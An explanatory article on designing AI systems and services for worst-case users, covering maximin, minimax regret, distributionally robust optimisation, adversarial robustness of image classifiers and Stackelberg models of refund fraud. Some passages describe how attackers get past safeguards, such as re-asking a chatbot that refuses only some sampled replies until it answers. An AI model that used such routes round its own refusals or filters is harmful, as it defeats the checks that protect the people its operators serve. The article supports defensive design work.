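# Designing AI systems for the worst case when users may oppose them

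## Opposed users and the criteria for designing against them

Designing an AI system for the worst case means choosing its behaviour so that the results stay acceptable even when a user is working against the designer's purpose. The problem arises with any service that strangers can use. A company that runs a chatbot or an automated claims desk decides in advance how the system will respond, and users then decide what to ask. Most users want what the company wants to provide, but some do not, and the company often cannot tell them apart from the message alone. Statisticians and economists were studying such choices by the 1940s, and designers of AI systems still use the criteria they developed.

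The designer chooses a policy, which is the written or learned rule that a system uses to choose its action or answer from what it observes. If the system observes the same thing from two users, its policy cannot treat them differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, therefore asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users asking which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find, so a plain answer about what to keep apart is probably the best reply to all of them. Anthropic wants the model to hesitate more over a request for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home, because that request is more clearly for something harmful.

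The designer also moves first. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, applies this to a user who claims to be a nurse and wants information about medication. If the claim alone is enough to get the answer, people will find out and tell others. In the long run, the system can trust only signals that are hard to fake, which might include an extensive chat history that credibly belongs to a nurse. The commentary recommends a decision rule that "works even if users largely know what it is".

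### Ordinary, partly opposed and adversarial users

An online shop might have an automated assistant that can look up orders and grant refunds. If an ordinary user asks when a parcel will arrive, the same answer is best for both the customer and the shop.

A partly opposed user's interests conflict with the designer's on some outcomes and match them on others. One example is a customer who receives a new kettle with a scratch and calls it broken in the hope of a full refund. The customer and the shop disagree about the size of the refund, but both would like to settle the matter quickly, and both gain if the customer orders again.

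Someone who poses as another customer to take over that person's account is a fully adversarial user. The shop cannot accept any outcome that would satisfy this user.

These labels describe what a person wants in one exchange, and the same person may ask about a parcel one day and exaggerate a scratch the next. The difference between partial and full opposition matters for design because a partly opposed user does not look for the reply that hurts the shop most. The kettle's owner, for example, just wants money back. A design that assumes every customer will make the most damaging possible request therefore guards against behaviour that this customer would never choose. This is why theorists study such users with game theory as well as worst-case analysis.

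The designer also has obligations to a partly opposed user. When the goals of a user and an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards the operator's instructions, with exceptions. The operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, for instance by having it deceive them in ways that damage them. A shop can have Claude stick to its refund policy, but it cannot have Claude invent a deadline to frighten a customer into dropping a claim.

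### Five criteria

The designer gets value $v(\pi,u)$ when user $u$ encounters policy $\pi$. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) starts from a principle that almost nobody disputes, which is to discard any option if another is never worse and sometimes better. Manski says there is no clearly best way to choose among the remaining options. The criteria below are competing ways to do so.

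**Expected value** picks the policy with the best average over a probability distribution $P$ of users:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[v(\pi,u)]$$

The designer has to supply $P$, from data or from judgement, and the answer can be sensitive to errors in it. A search for the best option under an estimated distribution tends to favour options that look better than they are because of errors in the estimate. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that different research communities have different names for this effect, such as the optimizer's curse and overfitting.

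**Maximin** drops the probabilities and picks the policy whose worst outcome over a set $U$ is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u\in U}\; v(\pi,u)$$

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around this rule, in work that began in 1939 and led to a treatise in 1950. The rule is called minimax when it is stated for losses instead of gains. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) recalls that Wald never argued for the rule in print and remarked only that it might appeal to some people.

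**Minimax regret** picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{u\in U}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} v(\pi',u) - v(\pi,u)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the regret, or what the designer would have gained by knowing in advance which user was coming. Savage usually gets credit for this version, though he thought Wald had done more than foreshadow it.

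Savage preferred minimax regret to plain maximin because maximin can ignore useful evidence. In his example, a person is about to use a ladder and suspects that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit whatever its condition. Using it brings 1 unit if the ladder is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. The maximin choice is to throw it away, which is sensible so far. Now add a free test that passes every sound ladder and wrongly passes one defective ladder in 100 (the test's figures are an addition to Savage's example). If the ladder is defective, a person who trusts the test can expect −1.09 on average, slightly worse than the −1 from throwing it away, so the maximin choice is still to throw it away, whatever the test shows. The minimax regret choice is to trust the test, because doing so has a regret of at most 0.09, while discarding a sound ladder has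 a regret of 2.

Minimax regret can also give odd advice, because it ignores how likely the outcomes are. Offered an even-money bet on whether the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970, someone following the rule would toss a coin to pick a side, even if they thought obsolescence very unlikely. Savage thought the rule was easiest to defend when the largest regret is small, because its user can then show any critic how little the choice could lose. He had become more critical by the preface to the second edition, where he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

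**Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO)** keeps the average but takes it under the worst probability distribution in a set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[v(\pi,u)]$$

Herbert Scarf usually gets the credit for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In 1958 he studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn and colleagues present DRO as a middle course between plain worst-case optimisation and maximising expected value. The first considers only the worst case in its set, however unlikely, which can make it too conservative to use, while the second relies on a distribution that nobody knows exactly. They also cite psychological evidence in favour of DRO, including Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of balls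 than on one with an unknown mix. That evidence shows a common preference, but not that a designer who acts on it will do better.

**Chance constraints**, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959, put a ceiling on the probability of a bad outcome and then maximise the average among the policies that respect it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[v(\pi,u)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(v(\pi,u) < c\big)\le \varepsilon$$

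Here $c$ is the lowest tolerable value and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated frequency of anything worse. Like expected value, the criterion requires a distribution, and that distribution must be accurate in the tail, where there is the least data.

### Worst case of what?

These formulas take the worst case over either a set $U$ of users or a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions. This is the uncertainty set, which contains all the cases (inputs, users, parameters or distributions) for which a robust design's guarantee holds. Allen Soyster introduced the idea to optimisation in a 1973 paper, where he replaced probabilities with a set of possible parameter values and looked for the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. Specialists in DRO usually call an uncertainty set of distributions an ambiguity set.

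A claim that a system is safe in the worst case is definite only if it specifies the set of inputs it covers. For a chatbot, the set might be every message people have sent so far, every message an attacker could find in ten hours, or every string of text up to some length. The worst case differs between these sets, and a guarantee for one may not hold for another. Robust optimisation is mainly the study of how to build such sets and what designers give up when they enlarge them.

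The size of the set also determines how cautious DRO is. DRO is the same as expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and it becomes maximin when the set contains every possible distribution, including one that puts all the weight on the most harmful user.

### An invented example

Suppose a service can answer everything, run a filter, or refuse everyone. The figures here are invented. Answering an ordinary user is worth 1, and answering an attacker is worth −500. The filter stops nine attacks in ten and wrongly blocks one ordinary request in twenty, so with the filter the average value is 0.95 for an ordinary user and −50 for an attacker. Refusing everyone is worth 0.

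| Policy | Ordinary user | Attacker | Average with 1 attacker in 100,000 | Average with 1 attacker in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | +1 | −500 | 0.995 | −4.01 |
| Filter | +0.95 | −50 | 0.949 | 0.44 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manski's principle does not eliminate any of the policies. Answering everything is best for ordinary users, and refusing is best against attackers. The filter works better than refusing for ordinary users and better than answering everything against attackers.

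A designer who is confident that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker, and who maximises expected value, answers everything, because that averages 0.995 per user against 0.949 for the filter. A designer who applies maximin to single users refuses everyone, because the worst result is −500 for answering everything, −50 for the filter and 0 for refusing. A third designer might know only that the share of attackers is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Each share is a probability distribution over the two kinds of user, so maximin over the shares is a small case of DRO. The worst averages are −4.01 for answering everything, 0.44 for the filter and 0 for refusing, so this designer chooses the filter.

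The last two designers followed the same rule with the same values but reached opposite decisions, because one took the worst case over users and the other took it over possible shares of attackers. Changing the largest share considered possible can also change the decision. Answering everything has the best worst case if attackers can never exceed about 1 in 9,000, while refusing everyone does if they might exceed about 1 in 54.

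Savage's complaint about the ladder also applies here. If the service had a filter that missed only 1 attack in 10,000 and blocked no more ordinary requests than before, the average loss from an attacker would fall from 50 to 0.05. Under maximin over single users, the service would still refuse everyone, because −0.05 is less than 0. Only a perfect filter would do as well as refusing. With the original filter, the service also refuses everyone under minimax regret, because filtering has a regret of 50 against an attacker, while refusing has a regret of only 1. With the better filter, the largest regret from filtering would fall to 0.05, so the service would filter under minimax regret instead of refusing everyone.

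Under a chance constraint, the choice of design depends on the tolerance. With 1 attacker in 100,000, a rule that allows a loss of 500 on at most 1 request in 500,000 excludes answering everything and leads to the filter. If the limit is relaxed to 1 in 50,000, answering everything is allowed again, and it has the highest average.

Anthropic's document contains thresholds of this kind, though no formula. Some tasks may be so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only 1 user in 1,000, or 1 in 1 million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little harm or because the benefit to everyone else is high. Expected value can account for both. Declining at 1 in 1 million makes sense on average if one misuse does more than about a million times as much harm as one ordinary answer does good. A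 few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, apply regardless of instructions, and these look more like maximin. Anthropic would also dispute the row of zeros in the table. It tells the model never to regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, since people go without information or leave legitimate work undone. Assigning a small negative value to each refusal would not change the maximin choice among single users, but it would make the outcome of that choice worse.

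The example leaves out how users respond to the policy. Early theorists wrote of games against nature, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared criteria for such games by the axioms behind them. In these games, conditions such as the weather do not depend on the policy. But attackers study the policy, so the share of attackers depends on it, and a share measured under one policy may not hold under another. If word spread that the service answered everything, a rise from 1 attacker in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000 would be enough to make the filter the better choice on average.

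### Kinds of evidence

Research on designs for opposed users offers several kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. A theorem can cover every case in an uncertainty set, including cases nobody has tried, if its assumptions hold. The proof cannot establish whether real users stay inside the set, which requires empirical evidence.

In a training experiment, researchers train a model against an attacker, or for the group of users it serves worst, and compare it with a model trained in the usual way. The comparison can show that the method caused an improvement, but only for the models and attackers tested. A stronger attacker may undo the result.

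In adversarial tests, people or programs try to make a finished system fail. One successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but even a thousand failed attacks don't rule one out, because other testers, more time or better tools might reveal it. Simulations that set AI agents against self-interested customers are easy to repeat, and they are informative to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

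Reports from deployed systems cover real users, so they are the best source on how a safeguard burdens people it isn't meant to stop. They are weaker on attacks, because an operator can count only the attacks it notices, and the company that writes the report usually chooses what to publish.

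## Theory: what robust optimisation guarantees and what it costs

Guarantees in robust optimisation usually concern a constraint that must not fail. A shop that lets an automated assistant pay refunds, for example, needs a reserve that covers the claims even if its estimates of them are wrong. In general terms, the designer wants the cheapest plan $x$ that satisfies $a^\top x\le b$, but does not know the coefficients $a$ exactly. The robust counterpart of this problem requires the constraint to hold for every $a$ in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

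$$\min_{x}\; c^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top x\le b\;\text{ for every } a\in\mathcal{U}$$

In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski intended robust optimisation for problems where even a slight violation of a constraint is unacceptable. They give the example of a bridge, which can become unstable after a small change in the forces on it.

*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists the assumptions behind basic robust optimisation. The designer fixes the plan before learning the true data, tolerates no violation while the data stay inside a chosen uncertainty set, and takes no responsibility for what happens outside it. An attacker can choose data outside the set, so a designer who expects attackers has to base the set on what they could do, and past data may be a poor guide to that.

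Read literally, the robust counterpart contains infinitely many constraints. If the constraint is linear, the designer can replace them all with one, by working out the largest value of $a^\top x$ over the set and keeping that value below $b$. The result is the original constraint plus a safety margin. Suppose each coefficient is $a_j+\hat a_j\zeta_j$, where $a_j$ is the estimate, $\hat a_j$ is the largest possible error and $\zeta_j$ lies between −1 and 1. For a plan with no negative entries, the margins are:

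| Uncertainty set | Errors it covers | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Every error at its worst at once | $\sum_j \hat a_j x_j$ |
| Ellipsoidal | Errors with $\sum_j\zeta_j^2\le\Omega^2$ | $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2x_j^2}$ |
| Budgeted | At most $\Gamma$ errors, each at its worst | Sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $\hat a_j x_j$ |

The box is the most cautious of these uncertainty sets. Soyster's 1973 model also set every coefficient to its worst value, an approach Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call extremely conservative. They prefer ellipsoids, which leave out the corners of the box, where many errors are large at once.

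A linear problem stays linear when the uncertainty set is a box or a budgeted set. With an ellipsoid, it becomes a conic quadratic program, which standard solvers can also handle at large scale. However, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) reports that the robust counterpart of an arbitrary convex problem is intractable in general. The output of a neural network is not even a convex function of its input.

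If no exact reformulation is available, Gorissen and colleagues recommend a loop in which the designer solves the problem for a short list of cases, searches for the case that breaks the solution most badly, adds it to the list and solves again. Adversarial training of neural networks follows much the same loop, except that its search may miss the worst case.

### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the budgeted set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The "price" is the performance a designer gives up in ordinary cases in return for a guarantee in the worst case. They showed that accepting a small chance of failure can greatly reduce this loss.

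Suppose the shop expects 100 refund claims, and its estimate of each could be off by at most 0.1 in either direction (in units of £100, so £10). To be safe against every combination of errors, the shop must hold 100 × 0.1 = 10 units more than the estimated total. To be safe against any 30 errors, it needs only 3. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that the claims exceed this smaller reserve is at most

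$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{30^2}{200}\right)\approx 0.011$$

Accepting a risk of about 1.1% lets the shop cut its margin by 70%, because independent errors mostly cancel out. If each error is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the total error is typically about 1 in size and exceeds 3 only about 0.09% of the time, so the 1.1% bound overstates the risk.

An ellipsoidal set with $\Omega=3$ has the same bound, $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$, and also requires a margin of 3 here. Its margin is smaller than the budgeted set's if the errors differ in size. If 30 of the estimates could be off by 0.1 and the other 70 by only 0.01, the budgeted margin would still be 3, but the ellipsoidal margin would be about 1.7.

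Bertsimas and colleagues compared robust methods with an exact probabilistic method on an investment problem. They used 300 months of returns on ten assets and traded expected return against the chance of losing money. The exact method did best on the data it was designed for, but its chance of loss was at most about 2 to 3% lower. When they randomly changed each return by up to 2%, one of the robust methods always beat the exact method. The robust methods solved 600 problems in under ten minutes, while the exact method took about 5.2 hours to solve eight. Robustness sacrificed little performance in this test, but the changes to the returns were random rather than chosen to hurt the investor.

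Some of the lost performance may also be avoidable. Gorissen and colleagues describe work by Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis, who noticed that several plans can tie in the worst case while one of them does better in other cases. A solver that optimises only for the worst case may return any of the tied plans. The remedy is to solve again, choosing the plan that performs best in an ordinary case from those that keep the worst-case result.

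### Why an opponent undoes the bargain

The 1.1% figure holds only if the errors are independent, and users who oppose the system can make them correlated. If all 100 customers find out that the assistant accepts exaggerated claims, every error can be +0.1 at once, and the shop needs the full 10 units.

A smaller group can also exhaust the reserve. If 20 of the 100 customers exaggerate by the full 0.1 and the other errors are still coin tosses, the reserve of 3 fails about 11% of the time. With 30 exaggerating, it fails about 45% of the time. The customers do not need to conspire, since a tip on a web forum would have the same effect.

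Weaker assumptions about the errors require a larger margin. Bertsimas and colleagues show that if only the mean and covariance of the errors are known, a margin of $\Delta$ standard deviations keeps the probability of failure to at most $1/(1+\Delta^2)$. If the shop knows that the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the total has a standard deviation of 1. To reduce the risk to 1.1%, the shop then needs a margin of about 9.4, nearly as much as full protection. Even this bound relies on averages and correlations that opponents can change. According to Gorissen and colleagues, if a designer knows only the range of each error, the box is the only set that gives a probability guarantee.

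An opponent can also remove protection that designers did not know they had. Gorissen and colleagues warn against confusing the chance that the uncertainty set contains the true errors with the chance that the constraint holds, which is usually much higher. With ten independent, normally distributed errors, a ball-shaped uncertainty set that contains the true errors only half the time can still limit failures of a linear constraint to about one in 900. This is because most errors outside the ball happen to be harmless, but an opponent who can choose errors outside it will pick the harmful ones.

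The budgeted set still gives one guarantee against opponents, which is that its margin covers any 30 errors, however well coordinated, as long as the other estimates are right. A shop could use this by limiting how many claims one person can influence, for instance by tying each claim to a verified purchase. The budget $\Gamma$ then stands for the number of claims an attacker controls, and the shop must justify that number with evidence about its checks instead of a theorem about independent errors.

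### Worst-case distributions

DRO avoids assuming that every user is hostile, but the designer still has to choose the set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues explain that early work mostly fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible ones. Later researchers therefore built sets around a nominal distribution $P_0$, usually the one observed in the data, with a radius the designer can adjust.

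A common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\log\frac{p}{p_0}\right]$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as $P$ puts more weight on events that are rare under $P_0$. Finding the worst distribution within radius $r$ looks like a search over infinitely many candidates. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce it to a simpler problem. They describe each candidate by its likelihood ratio $L=p/p_0$, which is how many times more probable it makes each event. The average loss is linear in $L$ and the divergence is convex in $L$, so they can use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to put a price on the distance from $P_0$. For a loss $\ell$, the result is

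$$\sup_{D(P\|P_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

The right-hand side contains only one extra variable and an average under $P_0$, and the designer can estimate that average from data. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each event by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so the events with the highest loss gain the most weight.

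In the earlier example of a service that can answer everything, filter or refuse everyone, the best choice depends on the radius. If the nominal distribution has 1 attacker in 100,000 users, answering everything has the best worst-case average for a radius below about 0.00017. The filter is best between 0.00017 and about 0.12, and refusing everyone is best above that. A radius of 0.059 allows up to 1 attacker in 100 users.

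If users fall into a fixed number of categories, statisticians can set the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. Gorissen and colleagues describe a method in which the radius is inversely proportional to the number of observations. With two kinds of user and a million observed requests, a 95% ball has a radius of about 0.0000019. If the ball is centred on a share of 1 attacker in 100,000, it allows only up to about 1.7 in 100,000, and the service would still answer everything. This radius protects against sampling error, but not against attackers who arrive because they have heard about the policy.

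A KL ball, however large its radius, also leaves out any new kind of attack that the nominal distribution rules out, because the divergence is infinite if $P$ gives any weight to an event with zero probability under $P_0$. Kuhn and colleagues cover an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball can contain new events near the old ones. For a chatbot, though, someone would have to define the distance between two messages, and a harmful request disguised in an unusual way might look far from everything in the data.

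Hu and Hong point out a further problem with rare but enormous losses. If losses have a heavy right tail under $P_0$, the worst-case average is infinite for every positive radius. The method works better for limits on the probability of failure, because the robust version of such a limit is a stricter limit under $P_0$. For example, a designer who wants at most 1 failure in 100 under every distribution in a ball of radius 0.059 has to aim for at most 1 in 100,000 under $P_0$.

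Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. It is a special case of DRO with a different set. As *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) sets out, the set contains every distribution that makes no event more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as $P_0$ does:

$$\sup_{p\le p_0/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{t}\Big\{t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max(\ell-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

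The best $t$ is the loss at the edge of the worst share. In the answering-service example, with 1 attacker in 100,000, the worst 1 in 1,000 users include every attacker. Attackers make up 1% of that group, so each policy has the same average loss there as in a population with 1 attacker in 100, and the filter does best. The designer only has to choose how much of the tail to protect, which is easier to explain to a manager than a KL radius.

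A designer can also assume that opponents distort only part of the traffic. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) includes a set of distributions in which a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability stays fixed and the rest can shift, up to a cap. The worst-case average over that set is $1-\varepsilon$ times the ordinary average plus $\varepsilon$ times the conditional value at risk. In the example, if a tenth of the probability can shift, answering everything scores 0.49 and the filter scores 0.90.

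### Who moves first

In all these problems the designer commits to a policy before the worst case appears. Moving second would be at least as good, since

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{u} v(\pi,u)\;\le\;\min_{u}\max_{\pi} v(\pi,u)$$

On the left, the user responds to a policy that is already fixed, while on the right, the designer sees the user before choosing a policy. A designer who waits can still choose any policy they could have fixed in advance, so waiting cannot make the worst result worse.

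Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example where the gap is as wide as it can be. The designer has to divide one unit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ so that $a_1x_1+x_2\ge 1$ and $x_1+a_2x_2\ge 1$. The coefficients are unknown, but they add up to 2 and each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A designer who sees the coefficients first can always succeed, by putting everything into $x_1$ if $a_1$ is at least 1 and everything into $x_2$ otherwise. A designer who has to commit in advance has no plan that works in every case. When $a_1$ is 0.5, the first constraint requires putting everything into $x_2$, and when $a_2$ is 0.5, the second requires putting everything into $x_1$. The two coefficients can never both be 0.5, but a fixed plan has to work in both cases.

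Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also prove that there is no such gap if the uncertainty in each constraint is separate from that in the others and the possible plans are bounded. A designer who commits to a plan before knowing the data can then guarantee as good a result as they could get in the worst single case if they knew the data first.

Delaying a decision helps only if the designer learns something useful in the meantime. Gorissen and colleagues give an example with two uncertain quantities and three decisions, two of which can wait until one of the quantities is known. Waiting for one quantity raised the guaranteed result from 29 to 31, but waiting for the other left it at 29. The shop can delay its decision on a refund by asking for a photograph first. This helps against a customer who claims a scratched kettle is broken, at least until customers learn to fake the photograph.

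Randomising can help a designer who must move first. Suppose the shop has enough staff to check either claims for damaged goods or claims for missing parcels, but not both. If it always checks the same kind, a fraudster who knows this files the other kind and always succeeds. If it tosses a fair coin for each claim to decide which kind to check, it catches half of the frauds on average, whichever kind people file and even if they know about the coin. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when two sides with directly opposed interests each have finitely many options and may randomise, the best expected result each side can guarantee doesn't depend on who commits to a strategy first.

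This benefit depends on the user not seeing the result of the coin toss before acting, and on failed attempts carrying some penalty. If a fair coin decides whether each claim gets through, a fraudster who can keep submitting claims without penalty has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The same applies to a chatbot that refuses a harmful request in only some of its sampled replies, because the user can ask again.

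Randomising also helps little when one policy is already safest against everyone. In the answering service example, maximin over single users still means refusing everyone, because any chance of an answer gives an attacker something to exploit. Under minimax regret, the service could filter about 2% of requests at random and refuse the rest, but this would lower its largest regret only from 1 to 0.98.

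### Accuracy against robustness

In these examples, robustness worsens performance in ordinary conditions because it means holding a reserve or refusing requests. For learned classifiers, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that a model that resists manipulation must sometimes make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and they proved this for a simple artificial problem.

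In one instance of the paper's model, a classifier has to tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features. Each is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. But averaging them cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

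Now an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. This is too little to flip the sign of the strong feature, but it can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier that averages the weak features is then right about 0.1% of the time, while one that uses the strong feature alone is still right 95% of the time.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. To be more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. But an attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and shift its weak features so that it looks exactly like one of those cases from the other class. A classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary inputs can therefore correctly classify at most a fraction $19\delta$ of attacked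 inputs, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. At 99% ordinary accuracy, that is at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that this conflict need not arise in real image data. If examples of different classes are always more than twice as far apart as an attacker can move an input, every attacked input stays closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found that the closest training images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so the images are more than three times as far apart as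 the argument requires. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods rather than the data.

Their theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from a finite sample. The measured gaps between images in a collection also do not establish whether the classes are separate among all the images a classifier could be given, because examples from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, two random examples from that problem almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, although the underlying distributions overlap and the conflict is real.

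Francesco Croce and colleagues maintain RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers tested with a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), RobustBench's ordinarily trained reference model classifies about 95% of clean images correctly and practically none of the attacked ones. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 94% on clean images and 74% on attacked ones. The best ordinarily trained models exceed 99% on clean images, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, and accuracy was still 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

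Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with far more computing power, and human accuracy on the attacked images levelled off at about the same point. They attributed this to attacks that change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If so, the uncertainty set is part of the problem, because it requires the classifier to keep the original label for what has become a different picture. The 74% could also be too high, because a stronger attack might cause errors that the standard ones did not.

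## Theory: users who are only partly opposed

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other side loses. Worst-case design in effect treats every user as the opponent in such a game. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can take any values, so some outcomes may be better than others for both sides, as is usually the case with a partly opposed user.

Take the customer who calls a scratched kettle broken. The shop can offer a partial refund at once, or it can ask for the kettle back and inspect it first. The customer can then settle or dispute the payment with their bank. In this invented table, the shop's payoff comes first in each cell:

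| | Customer settles | Customer disputes the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Partial refund at once | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| Inspection first | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |

A shop that treats the customer as an enemy looks only at its own payoffs and expects a dispute whatever it does. It inspects first, because that limits its loss to 2 instead of 4. But the customer would rather settle in either case, since settling gets them 3 instead of 1 if the shop offers a refund, and 1 instead of 0 if it inspects. If the shop took this into account, it would offer the refund, and each side would get 3 instead of the 1 they get when it inspects.

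But the shop has to be right about what the customer wants. If a dispute after a refund were worth 4 to the customer, the customer would take the refund and then dispute the payment, and inspecting first would be the better policy. One advantage of maximin is that the designer can apply it without knowing anything about users' aims.

### Committing to a policy that users can see

In the Stackelberg model, each user responds to the designer's policy $\pi$ in the way that is best for them. A user's type $\theta$ describes what they want. If $w_\theta(\pi,r)$ is the payoff to a user of type $\theta$ from response $r$, that user chooses

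$$r_\theta(\pi)=\arg\max_r\; w_\theta(\pi,r)$$

In the Bayesian version of the model, the designer knows only the share $\mu_\theta$ of each type and solves

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_\theta \mu_\theta\, v\big(\pi,r_\theta(\pi)\big)$$

where $v$ is the designer's payoff. Maximin would replace each user's own best response with the response that is worst for the designer.

Suppose the shop inspects a random share $q$ of refund claims and publishes that share. An inspection costs the shop £4 and always exposes an exaggerated claim. If nobody inspects the claim, exaggerating brings the customer an extra £20 at the shop's expense. A regular customer who is caught loses an account worth £30 to them, so exaggerating pays only if $20(1-q)>30q$, or when the shop inspects fewer than 40% of claims. A professional fraudster with a throwaway account loses only £5 and keeps exaggerating until the shop inspects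 80%.

If 1 customer in 10 is a professional, the shop does best to inspect 40% of claims (or slightly more, since regular customers are indifferent at exactly 40%). It then spends £1.60 per claim on inspections and loses £1.20 to professionals, for a total of £2.80. Inspecting 80% would deter everyone but cost £3.20, so it is better only when professionals make up more than about 13% of customers. A shop that expected every customer to exaggerate, whatever it did, would inspect every claim at £4 each.

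Von Neumann's result that the order of commitment doesn't matter holds only for zero-sum games. Here, the shop gains by committing first. If it waited until claims arrived to decide whether to inspect them, it would have no reason to pay for inspections when it expected honest claims, so customers would start to exaggerate. In equilibrium, customers exaggerate a fifth of claims, because at that rate an inspection saves exactly what it costs. The shop then loses £4 per claim, compared with £2.80 if it publishes its inspection rate and keeps to it.

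### Learning what types of user there are

The shop in this example knows what each type of customer stands to lose and how common each type is. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a designer who starts out knowing neither and faces a new user in each of $T$ rounds. They measure total regret, which is how much more the designer loses over all the rounds than under the best fixed policy. This comparison must account for how users would have responded to that policy. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses the same idea, under the name Stackelberg regret, for classifiers whose users adapt to them.

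If the designer sees only what each user did, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret. In the games that Bollini and colleagues construct to prove this, users behave as the designer wants only under a small region of policies. The designer observes the same thing everywhere outside that region, and so can do little but search one region after another. If a user's payoffs take $L$ bits to write down, the regret can grow in proportion to $2^{2L}$, which is about $2^{64}$ for ordinary 32-bit numbers. This result is about the hardest games, and a refund desk may be much easier. In the inspection example, the shop could try a few rates and notice that exaggeration falls sharply at 40% and again at 80%.

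The designer can do better if they learn each user's type after the round. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm first estimates how common the types are and sets the rarest aside. It then works out how the remaining types respond to different policies, drops the policies that are clearly worse, and repeats the process with half the tolerance for error.

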